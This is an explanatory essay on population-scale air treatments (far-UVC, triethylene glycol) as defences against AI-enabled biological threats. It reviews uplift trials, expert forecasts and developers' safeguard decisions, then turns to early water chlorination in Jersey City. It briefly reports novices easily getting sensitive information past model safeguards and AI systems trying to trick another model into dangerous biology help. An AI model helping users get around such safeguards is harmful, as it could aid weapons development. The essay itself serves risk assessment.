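# Deploying defensive technologies against AI-enabled biological threats before their safety is fully known

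## The question and the technologies it concerns

Several technologies can remove or kill viruses in the air of a room while people are using it. Researchers who fear a deliberately engineered pandemic would like some of them running in schools, offices and stations before any outbreak begins, because artificial intelligence and cheaper genetic engineering may enable many more people to make dangerous pathogens. Two of these technologies, far-UVC and triethylene glycol (TEG), act directly on the air people are breathing. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with wavelengths of about 200 to 235 nanometres, and TEG is a chemical that a dispenser releases as a thin vapour. If governments adopted either one widely, most people would have their skin, eyes or lungs exposed to it nearly every day for life, and nobody has followed a general population exposed for close to that long.

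Both are population-scale defences, which reach nearly everyone in shared air, water or buildings, mostly without individual choice. The dispute is over the evidentiary standard, meaning what kind of evidence, and how much, a government or building owner should have before switching them on. A demanding standard guards against harms that appear long after exposure (those with a long latency) and against risks that are small for each person but harm many people across a population. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure caused one serious illness a year for every 100,000 people exposed. In a trial that followed 2,000 people for five years, the expected number of cases would be 0.1, while a country of 300 million would have 3,000 cases a year.

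Waiting for evidence also risks harm, namely whatever a defence would be expected to prevent in the meantime. Patrick McKenzie, in *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, complains that some people would want decades of study before allowing ultraviolet lamps into classrooms, yet nobody demands a study before letting influenza kill several hundred thousand people next year. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because those deaths count as harm from delay only to the extent that the lamps would have prevented them, which still has to be shown. Swett, who runs the pandemic-defence non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, put the base rate of pandemics at 2 to 3 per cent a year. That compounds to between 18 and 26 per cent over a decade, not counting engineered pandemics.

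### Defence as an answer to AI risk

Most proposals for preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism focus on the AI itself. Developers train models to refuse, filter their outputs, or restrict who may use them. A complementary idea is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) drew on climate policy, where developing low-emission technology early can prevent a bad outcome. Their *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the underlying principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

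Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain why limits on AI are unlikely to be enough alone. The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers can afford a risky model, more of them will release one without safeguards, and users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model they can download. Limits also restrict good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to students and vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by making harmful use harder (avoidance), reducing the harm when someone attempts it (defence), and limiting the damage afterwards (remedy). Treated air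 belongs mainly under defence, because it reduces the number of people who catch a pathogen after someone releases it.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form under the name defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls for technologies that favour the defender without giving more power to a central authority, and imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out partly because air filtering is already everywhere. 80,000 Hours reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the idea. This philosophy is in some tension with the measures at issue here, because Buterin blames coercive vaccine mandates for a lasting political backlash, and pupils have less choice about a lamp in their school's ceiling than people have about a filter in their own home.

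One objection that Buterin found especially compelling is that if very capable AI is only a few years off, there is no time to build all these defences, so society must also slow the dangerous technology. He responds by proposing legal liability and, if that proves too weak, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Short timelines make it riskier to wait for a ten-year safety study of air treatment, but they also reduce the share of buildings that anyone could equip in time.

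Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranks the options differently in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He puts safeguards on models first, then legislation, then defences against the attack itself, including research on far-UVC. He expects little of these defences for now, because a pathogen spreads on its own while detection, vaccination and treatment all require huge numbers of people to be organised quickly. This is a good argument against relying on an emergency response, but a much weaker one against equipment that is already running before the first infected person arrives.

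### Whom each defence exposes

Some defences, chiefly monitoring, don't expose people to any substance or radiation. *Advancing Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, an MIT thesis, covers both far-UVC and a form of monitoring that sequences genetic material in blood to find viruses nobody was looking for. False alarms and lost privacy are real drawbacks of monitoring, but it poses no toxic risk. Other defences, such as stockpiled masks and new vaccines, reach people only in an emergency, when the danger is present and visible. Exposure to these defences is usually short, and individuals can often refuse them.

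Treated air reaches everyone every day, which makes it both useful and hard to judge. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, a review written mostly at Rutgers University, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) note that people spend about 90 per cent of their time indoors and that the most contagious diseases tend to travel through air. Air treatment works against unidentified pathogens, including those that spread before symptoms appear. Permanent masking could in principle do the same, but they expect that many people would refuse and that it would harm schooling, work and mental health. Air treatment is therefore the measure most likely to be in place on the first day of an outbreak, but healthy people must also live with it through years without such an outbreak.

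### How the technologies work

Filtration is the most familiar of these technologies. A fan drives air through a dense mesh of fibres that traps particles, including those carrying viruses. A high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, the size hardest to trap, and a higher share of larger and smaller ones. But a filter cleans only the air that passes through it. Many building ventilation systems have fans too weak for HEPA filters, and portable units are noisy enough that people turn them down.

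Lerner and colleagues identify no long-term health risk from filters, which also remove smoke and dust. The case for going further is that filters don't protect people enough. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles among unvaccinated schoolchildren in which HEPA filters, much more ventilation and large portable cleaners combined left the risk 30 times higher than vaccination with ordinary air. The model shows that filters and ventilation protect less than vaccination, but it doesn't show that light or vapour would protect enough.

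Upper-room UVC is an older technology that uses germicidal light from mercury lamps, mostly at 254 nanometres. The light creates new bonds between the bases in a microbe's DNA or RNA, so the microbe can no longer copy itself. Because the light also burns skin and eyes, installers shine it across the room above people's heads and use louvres to keep it there. Body heat, a ceiling fan or the ventilation carries contaminated air up into the beam and clean air back down. The method needs a ceiling higher than about 8 feet, preferably 9. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it as well established, but as a supplement to ventilation and filtration, not a replacement.

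Far-UVC damages microbes too, but at a wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, that proteins absorb strongly. The protein-rich outer layer of human skin absorbs most of the light before it reaches the living cells underneath. A virus or bacterium is too small to have such a layer. Lamps can therefore shine directly into an occupied room, even one with a low ceiling, and treat the air between people. The usual source is a krypton-chloride lamp. Works in Progress' *The death rays that guard life* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 per cent of the lamp's unfiltered output lies at longer wavelengths with much stricter exposure limits, so a good lamp has an optical filter to block them. Some lamps on the market may emit no far-UVC at all.

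A dispenser vaporises liquid TEG, which spreads through the room and, according to Lerner and colleagues, kills microbes by drying them out. It needs no light or powerful airflow, and the vapour is usually invisible. Researchers tried TEG in hospitals and barracks in the 1940s, then largely lost interest, partly because they could not keep the concentration steady. Makers of theatrical fog later solved that problem. In recent chamber experiments, TEG inactivated a test virus at concentrations as low as 0.012 milligrams per cubic metre, hundreds of times lower than those used in the 1940s.

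### Equivalent air changes, and what they leave out

Engineers compare fans, lamps and vapours using equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the rate of fresh-air ventilation that would reduce live airborne microbes as much as a given measure does. Under the definition in the California Department of Public Health's *Interim Guidance for Ventilation Filtration and Air Quality in Indoor Environments*, a building manager can add outdoor air and filtered air together. Lerner and colleagues extend the unit to disinfection.

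A room 15 feet by 15 feet with an 8-foot ceiling has a volume of 1,800 cubic feet. A portable cleaner that delivers 300 cubic feet of clean air a minute supplies 18,000 cubic feet an hour, which is 10 times the room's volume, or 10 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH). The US CDC's *Ventilation in Buildings* (2023) recommends at least 5 air changes an hour in occupied spaces.

The percentage by which an air cleaner reduces airborne virus means little unless the room's original ventilation is also known. If the air mixes well and an infected person sheds virus steadily, the virus settles at a level inversely proportional to the total number of air changes per hour. A cleaner that adds 10 air changes an hour to a stuffy room with 2 brings the total to 12, and the virus falls to 2/12 of its former level, a drop of 83 per cent. In a room that already had 6, the same cleaner gives a drop of 62.5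 per cent.

| Technology | What people in the room meet | Example of a rate, in eACH |
|---|---|---|
| Portable filter | Noise, moving air | 10 (calculation above) |
| Upper-room UVC | Faint reflected light | 24 (tuberculosis bacteria, hospital rooms) |
| Far-UVC | Direct light on skin and eyes | 35 or 184 (*Staphylococcus aureus*, test chamber) |
| TEG | Vapour in each breath | 8.6 to 16.5 (test virus, with ventilation) |

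The last three rates come from Lerner and colleagues' review and can't be ranked against each other, because the microbes and rooms differ. Both far-UVC figures come from Eadie and colleagues, who tested weaker and stronger light. The weaker light stayed within a conservative exposure limit (the dose per working day that an expert body considers safe), while the stronger light met only a newer, looser limit. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* reports the stronger light's result as a 98.4 per cent fall in airborne bacteria, which is consistent with 184 extra air changes only if the chamber already had about 3.

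Assumptions about air movement matter even more. In 2024 researchers ran four far-UVC lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages, which stirred up a mouse virus. Works in Progress puts the result at 36 or more equivalent air changes an hour (eACH). Lerner and colleagues quote an estimate of 2,960, which assumes poor mixing. These estimates from one experiment differ about eightyfold, so a single eACH figure is a weak guide to how many infections a lamp would prevent.

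Efficacy, a technology's effect under test conditions, differs from effectiveness, its effect on illness in ordinary use. Canadian hospitals are about to test the effectiveness of a fan-assisted upper-room device. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), an October press release from a coalition against hospital infections, cites University of Leeds tests in which the device reduced airborne pathogens by up to 99.7 per cent. The planned pilots will test whether it also reduces the spread of respiratory illness. It may not, because people turn equipment off and infect one another in places that have none. Lerner and colleagues add that removing 99 per cent of virus from a large, nearly empty cinema could do less good than removing 95 per cent from a crowded subway car.

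### Why a permanent measure must meet stricter demands

Lerner and colleagues give five reasons why a measure that runs before any outbreak must meet a higher standard than one that people switch on during an outbreak.

- It must be more effective, because an engineered pathogen would probably be more contagious, deadlier and better at evading vaccines than a natural one.
- It must cost less to run. An emergency measure operates for a few months in essential places, a permanent one nearly every day wherever people share air.
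- It must carry less health risk and less nuisance, since a dose or a noise that is tolerable for weeks may not be tolerable for decades.
- The public must accept it when no threat is in sight. Gratitude for a new device during a pandemic may not last.
- It must survive neglect and misuse, because the will to maintain equipment fades along with the memory of the danger.

The need for more effectiveness comes from the pathogen being engineered, not from the measure being permanent. A lamp that only reduced colds and influenza might still be worth installing. The demands also conflict, because more light or vapour kills pathogens faster but raises both the dose people receive and the cost. Cost estimates vary widely. Lerner and colleagues give $10,000 to $20,000 a year for enough far-UVC to disinfect 1,000 square feet, while Works in Progress quotes $2,500 for a typical lamp covering that area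 and $600 for a newer model. Upper-room UVC is cheaper but harder to maintain, since repainting a wall or moving furniture can change the reflections enough that the beams need recalibrating.

*Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* notes that no authority in the United States clearly has the job of weighing all this for far-UVC. Anyone may buy a lamp, and no regulator vouches for it.

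### Three answers and two precedents

One answer is to deploy now and keep doses within existing exposure limits. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* concludes that current evidence supports using far-UVC this way. Lerner and colleagues, using evidence up to May 2024, would deploy far-UVC and TEG first where most visits are brief, and would wait for population studies to confirm their safety before deploying them where people spend long days. A more cautious answer is to wait for trials in real buildings, such as the cluster-randomised trials at the end of Blueprint Biosecurity's research plan, which would randomly assign whole groups of people to treated or untreated air.

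Chlorination and fluoridation of drinking water are the usual comparisons because, before anyone could know the effects of lifelong exposure, each added a chemical to a supply that nearly everyone used. Jersey City began continuous chlorination in 1908 to prevent deadly epidemics, whereas fluoride was added to water to prevent tooth decay. The two cases therefore show how early adoption turned out when the expected benefit was very large and when it was modest.

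## How strong the evidence of AI-enabled biological risk is

The value of treating air depends partly on how likely someone is to use AI to start an epidemic. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, so researchers can't estimate the probability from past cases. Instead, they have tested what AI models know about virology, compared how beginners perform in a laboratory with and without AI, and asked experts to forecast. Much of this work tries to measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that AI gives a person compared with other sources, such as a search engine.

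### Knowledge tests

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model answering must pick out all the true ones, so a random guess succeeds at most one time in 16. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except colleagues and AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1 per cent right, while the best model got 43.8 per cent. That model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94 per cent of the virologists.

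The virologists who scored 22 per cent presumably still run working laboratories, so the score should not be equated with practical ability. Like any written test, this one does not measure manual skill. In its questions, an expert has also already noticed the problem and described it in the correct terms. A beginner may never get that far, and would then have to recognise when the model's answer was wrong.

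Models' earlier low scores were more informative about risk than their high scores are now. When models did worse than experts, a developer could cite the tests as a reason not to worry. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so the tests alone can no longer rule out a risk, as a senior author on the laboratory trial described below points out in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

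### Beginners with and without AI

The early experiments on people found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved answers about biological threats only mildly compared with the internet alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. In another experiment, the research institute RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

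The results on written and computer tasks changed with the models of mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

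The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science and programming experience typically did one computing task each. All participants knew whether they had AI. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain an effect whose lower bound is 2.63. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

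*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

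Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks model rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

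Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, this result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the observed success rate without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

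The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks (the core three plus two simpler measurements), they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, the upper end of the range makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled an average beginner's chance of completing such a task.

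Several things may explain why models that outscored virologists helped beginners so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups in the study named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

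A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, help from other people, and a better model. OpenAI reports that in an experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. That is progress in the area where the trial's models did badly, although a beginner would still have to carry out the procedure.

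Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. The two 2026 papers support this for beginners using models from mid-2025. They provide much less evidence on whether AI can help a team of experts develop something new, which METR considers essential to study and substantially harder to test. Evidence on newer models is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by an AI company, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The trial compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, so it can't show how much either model helps beyond internet access. Its result was not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

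### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A laboratory trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether they would get the materials and manage to release what they made. Forecasters have to account for all of this in a single probability. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

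In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 77 people a similar question, before and after telling them the result of the Active Site trial. The question was about a human-caused outbreak, explicitly including laboratory accidents, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The table's last column shows what each yearly figure would amount to over ten years if it stayed the same.

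| Who forecast, and on what assumption | Median for 2028 | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 3% |
| July 2025 experts, if AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| July 2025 experts, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |
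| Parry and colleagues' panel, before the trial result | 0.3% | 3% |
| The same panel, after the trial result | 0.2% | 2% |
| The 15 panellists who had predicted the trial best, after the result | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody can check forecasts of such a rare event against a run of outcomes, but some of the forecasters' other predictions can already be checked. Most of the July 2025 participants underestimated how well AI would do on written tests. They expected it to match the best virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' panel overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. It expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists on that panel, who knew the laboratory work best, were the furthest off.

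The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent should be read cautiously for the same reason. Its condition has been met since April 2025, so taken literally, the experts' estimate should now be 1.5 per cent. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel in August 2025 or later, after o3's score was public, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the second survey asked different people about a slightly broader event. A likely explanation is that the July experts imagined a model with that score would be far more useful in practice than o3 was. When Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the median forecast rose only to 0.7 per cent.

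The forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. Before the trial result, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Calculating expected deaths requires the average forecast as well as the median. If every forecast was as low as the published quartiles allow, the average was (0 + 0.005 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.33 per cent. The true average could be much higher, because a few very high forecasts would raise it without changing the median.

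### What the developers decided

AI companies had to act before most of this evidence existed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3). Zhang and colleagues report that it did so partly because, in its own trials, the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. According to Fortune (2025), this rating applies to a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. Soon afterwards, it treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as "High" too.

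Companies' decisions to add safeguards are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company following this rule will add them when its tests are inconclusive as well as when they find a real effect.

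In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model is below CB-2, the level at which AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 too, but it called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic offers to the general public, has safeguards that block high-risk biological tasks.

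OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, mainly covers cyberattacks, where Astra reached the company's "Critical" level. It reports high refusal rates when other AI systems tried to trick Astra into giving dangerous help, including on biology.

Developers can test their models without safeguards and see results that outsiders don't, but they are also judging their own products. The group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 and criticised the decision's dependence on labour-intensive tests with people. The CB-1 claim is also hard to compare with the Active Site trial. The models may have improved greatly in a year, or "meaningfully help" may cover gains as small as the 1.4-fold estimate from 2025.

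### The sceptics' case and the replies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review first posted in December 2024, found that research on AI-enabled biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The later Active Site trial had a preregistered design and is much less open to these criticisms. Sceptics can still argue that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs practical skill, materials and the will to kill large numbers of people.

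The Active Site trial is the sceptics' best evidence that lack of skill is a barrier, since more than nine in ten participants failed even with a laboratory provided. The barrier does not stop everyone, because five people in the trial completed all the core tasks without any AI. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that people overstate the barrier of hands-on knowledge, and that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live, disease-causing virus from purchased DNA. But the trial measured whether beginners succeeded, which accurate guidance does not guarantee. Automation may matter more in the long run. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a laboratory robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly.

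The trial did not include the obstacle of obtaining materials. An attacker who starts from a genetic sequence has to obtain DNA, and suppliers can check their customers and orders. Chan and colleagues warn that these checks often look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and that AI-assisted design may make this less reliable. The July 2025 experts still expected mandatory screening, together with safeguards on models, to undo most of the added risk. This is somewhat relevant to decisions about treating air with light or vapour, because screening DNA orders exposes nobody to either.

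The number of attackers is the least studied of the three and remains uncertain. As an illustration, if one group made a serious attempt every ten years with a 3 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk would be 0.3 per cent, and AI that doubled the chance of success would raise it to 0.6 per cent. Sceptics can argue that few people with the skill want to spread a disease that could also kill their friends and supporters. But people who had the motive and no realistic means may never have tried, so the record of past attempts could be a poor guide once the work gets easier. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. They also point out that organised groups can pool their skills and that insiders can get around checks on access.

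### A defensible range

A defensible range for the probability of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths is about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent a year over the next few years. The lower figure is the forecast made by the panellists who had best predicted the Active Site trial, after they had seen its result. The upper figure is the July 2025 experts' forecast for a world with very capable AI. Values below 1 per cent have better support, because Parry and colleagues' panel forecast only 0.7 per cent even when assuming a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. That panel did allow for some progress, expecting 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If newer models help beginners much more than this, the upper half of the range becomes more plausible. The range is a judgement with no statistical guarantee, and many of the forecasters gave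 figures far below it.

The forecasts cover accidents and attacks that involve no AI, so AI accounts for only part of the risk they estimate. They also include pathogens that spread by routes other than air, against which lamps and vapours would do little. They leave out attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 people, and above that threshold they count an outbreak that kills 200,000 people the same as one that kills 200 million.

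The largest omission is natural disease. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year worldwide, with far fewer deaths in most years and far more in a few. If the yearly probability of a human-caused outbreak is 0.3 per cent, each outbreak would have to kill about 830 million people on average to match that toll. At 1.5 per cent, the figure is about 170 million. Unless engineered outbreaks would be that deadly, most of the deaths that treating air could prevent would come from natural pandemics, so the case for treating air depends less on AI than its advocates' concern with engineered pathogens might suggest.

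## Chlorination: a court case and the mortality records

On 26 September 1908, a private company began adding bleach to the drinking water of Jersey City, New Jersey. It was the first American city to chlorinate its supply continuously, and nobody had studied the long-term effects of drinking chlorinated water. How well the case supports adopting other population-scale defences early depends on what people knew in 1908 and on how many lives the bleach saved, a number economists still dispute.

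### Bleach instead of sewers

The company was in a hurry because of a lawsuit. It had built a reservoir at Boonton, 23 miles west of Jersey City, under a contract that required pure and wholesome water. The city, which was to pay $7,595,000 for the works, sued, claiming they did not meet the contract. In May 1908 a state court found that perhaps two or three times a year the water arrived with too many bacteria, including kinds that come from sewage. According to papers printed for a later appeal to the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals (1918), the court allowed the city to deduct the cost of building sewers for the towns upstream unless the company came up with another way to keep the water clean within ninety days.

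John Leal, a physician who advised the company, chose bleach. The engineers George Fuller, George Johnson and Rudolph Hering designed the plant. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Michael McGuire, an engineer who wrote a book about the case, credits Leal and Fuller in DrexelNow's *How Two Men Helped Rid the U.S. of Typhoid*. Johnson swore that he had recommended the treatment himself after trying it at the Chicago Stock Yards that summer. According to *How One Man Poisoned a City's Water Supply*, Leal acted in almost complete secrecy, without official permission, public notice or a pilot study. Even the company's proposal to the court, in the passage the city later quoted, called the treatment active oxygen and did not mention bleach.

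Workers at the plant stirred bleaching powder into tanks of water, and the solution ran through an adjustable opening into the pipe leaving the reservoir. There it formed hypochlorous acid, which kills bacteria by oxidising them. A typical dose was 10 pounds of powder per million gallons, or a little over one part in a million by weight.

Chemists had known since at least 1892 that bleach could disinfect water in the laboratory. Mason's *Purification of Water Supplies*, a paper of the period, describes adding bleach to water contaminated with fresh human faeces and finding no live gut bacteria afterwards, even at the smallest dose. Engineers in England and Germany had also used bleach on water, but as an emergency measure and nearly always with filters. This was good evidence that bleach killed germs, but nobody had comparable evidence about how a lifetime of drinking treated water would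 affect people.

### The lawsuit as a safety review

The court asked William Magie, a former head of New Jersey's Court of Chancery, to investigate whether the bleach plant was an adequate substitute for sewers. He heard testimony that filled about 3,000 pages, which made the case the closest thing to a safety review that chlorination received at the time.

Most of the evidence Magie relied on was bacterial. The company's experts spent months comparing water leaving the reservoir with water three-quarters of a mile down the pipe and water delivered in Jersey City. They looked especially for *Bacillus coli*, a gut bacterium whose presence showed that sewage, and so possibly typhoid, had entered the water. Magie concluded that the plant had practically eliminated such germs.

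The evidence on toxicity was thinner. Johnson summarised it in a paper on water purification for the US Geological Survey. G. A. Hulett, a Princeton professor, had looked for free chlorine in the treated water and found none, though he thought that 6.4 parts per trillion might be there in theory. Others at the hearing replied that, at that concentration, an adult would have to drink more than 2.5 million gallons to get the dose that doctors sometimes gave typhoid patients. Drinking that much would take about 13,700 years at half a gallon a day.

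The calculation rules out poisoning by free chlorine, but a sick person's tolerance of a dose for a short time is weak evidence that a smaller dose is safe when taken daily for decades. The calculation also covers only one substance, and chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form others, including the trihalomethanes that chemists found there in the 1970s. Johnson, who had helped to design the plant, nevertheless called the method "entirely harmless".

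Magie reported in May 1910 that the treatment left nothing harmful in the water and made it pure and wholesome. The city objected that bleach was poisonous in large enough amounts, that the treatment left the filth in the water, and that safety would depend on the care of the workers who measured out the bleach. The city also called the treatment an experiment whose effect over a period of years was "unknown and now unknowable". The court overruled these objections in November 1910, and a higher court upheld the decision in July 1911.

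The city was right that the long-term effects were unknown. No one could have known them in 1910, because the longest continuous use on a city's supply had lasted less than two years when Magie reported. But the city also stood to save the price of a sewer system if it won, and the court had to decide whether a company had met a contract, a narrower question than whether a population should drink water treated with bleach for life. Magie's findings concerned germs and chemicals and did not rest on any comparison of illness between people who drank the water and people who did not.

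Residents had been drinking the treated water for more than 19 months before Magie reported, so the review could only have stopped a practice already under way. The company's lawyers wrote that the discovery had been made almost under Magie's eye, and that experiments were giving new results while witnesses were still testifying. The court kept one safeguard by allowing either side to return and ask for a further order.

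### What the engineers took back

The city returned to court in 1918, with Johnson and Fuller now on its side. Both swore that they would not have testified as they did in 1909 if they had known what they later learned. Johnson had begun publishing his doubts in September 1910, two months before the court confirmed findings based partly on his testimony.

They complained that bleach was unreliable. It could not reach bacteria inside particles of sewage, and these particles broke up on the way to the city. It worked more slowly in very cold water. Organic matter used up a varying share of each dose, and no test could predict how much. Fuller explained that treated water took 60 hours or more to reach the point in Jersey City where staff sampled it daily, so by the time a laboratory noticed an inadequate dose, people were already drinking the water. Operators couldn't add extra bleach to be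 safe, because residents complained of the taste. The river had also become more polluted. Fuller put its average *B. coli* count at more than 40,000 per 100 cubic centimetres. He and other advisers to a US–Canadian commission had recommended a limit of 500 for water that was still to be purified.

Affidavits written for one side of a lawsuit deserve some suspicion, and the company's expert replied that competent scientists already knew about the effect of cold. A judge dismissed the city's petition in October 1918, and the city appealed. Still, Fuller's explanation of the 60-hour delay describes a real weakness in the 1909 evidence. Average counts could be good for months despite a few bad days, and the water was treated because of those few bad days each year.

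The city's 1918 petition listed 13 pieces of new evidence, and none was a report of illness caused by chlorine. This is mildly reassuring, since the city had every reason to mention any such harm it knew of. It is still weak evidence of safety, because ten years is a short time for a disease with a long latency to appear, and the petition cited no study that had looked for one.

### Public resistance and rapid adoption

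Most Americans disliked the idea of chemicals in their water. In 1894 Thomas Drown, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called chemical disinfection "repellent", and McGuire thinks most scientists and engineers of the 1890s agreed. McGuire traces part of the public's fear to food makers who bulked out their products with cheap chemicals and to medicines that rarely cured anything. This distrust was reasonable, since people could not easily check what a company put in their water.

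The resistance faded quickly. By 1911, Johnson could list Brooklyn, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, St. Louis, Montreal and many other cities as users. McGuire, quoted in DrexelNow, estimates that by 1914 more than 21 million people drank chlorinated water, 53 per cent of those on municipal supplies. The treatment was cheap and needed no large basins, and cities that already had filters could run them faster. Because chlorination spread so quickly, millions of people were exposed before anyone had followed the first users for even six years.

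McGuire credits filtration and especially chlorine with the disappearance of typhoid and the steep fall in infant deaths that followed. The timing fits, but deaths from many causes were falling in American cities at the same time.

### How many deaths clean water prevented

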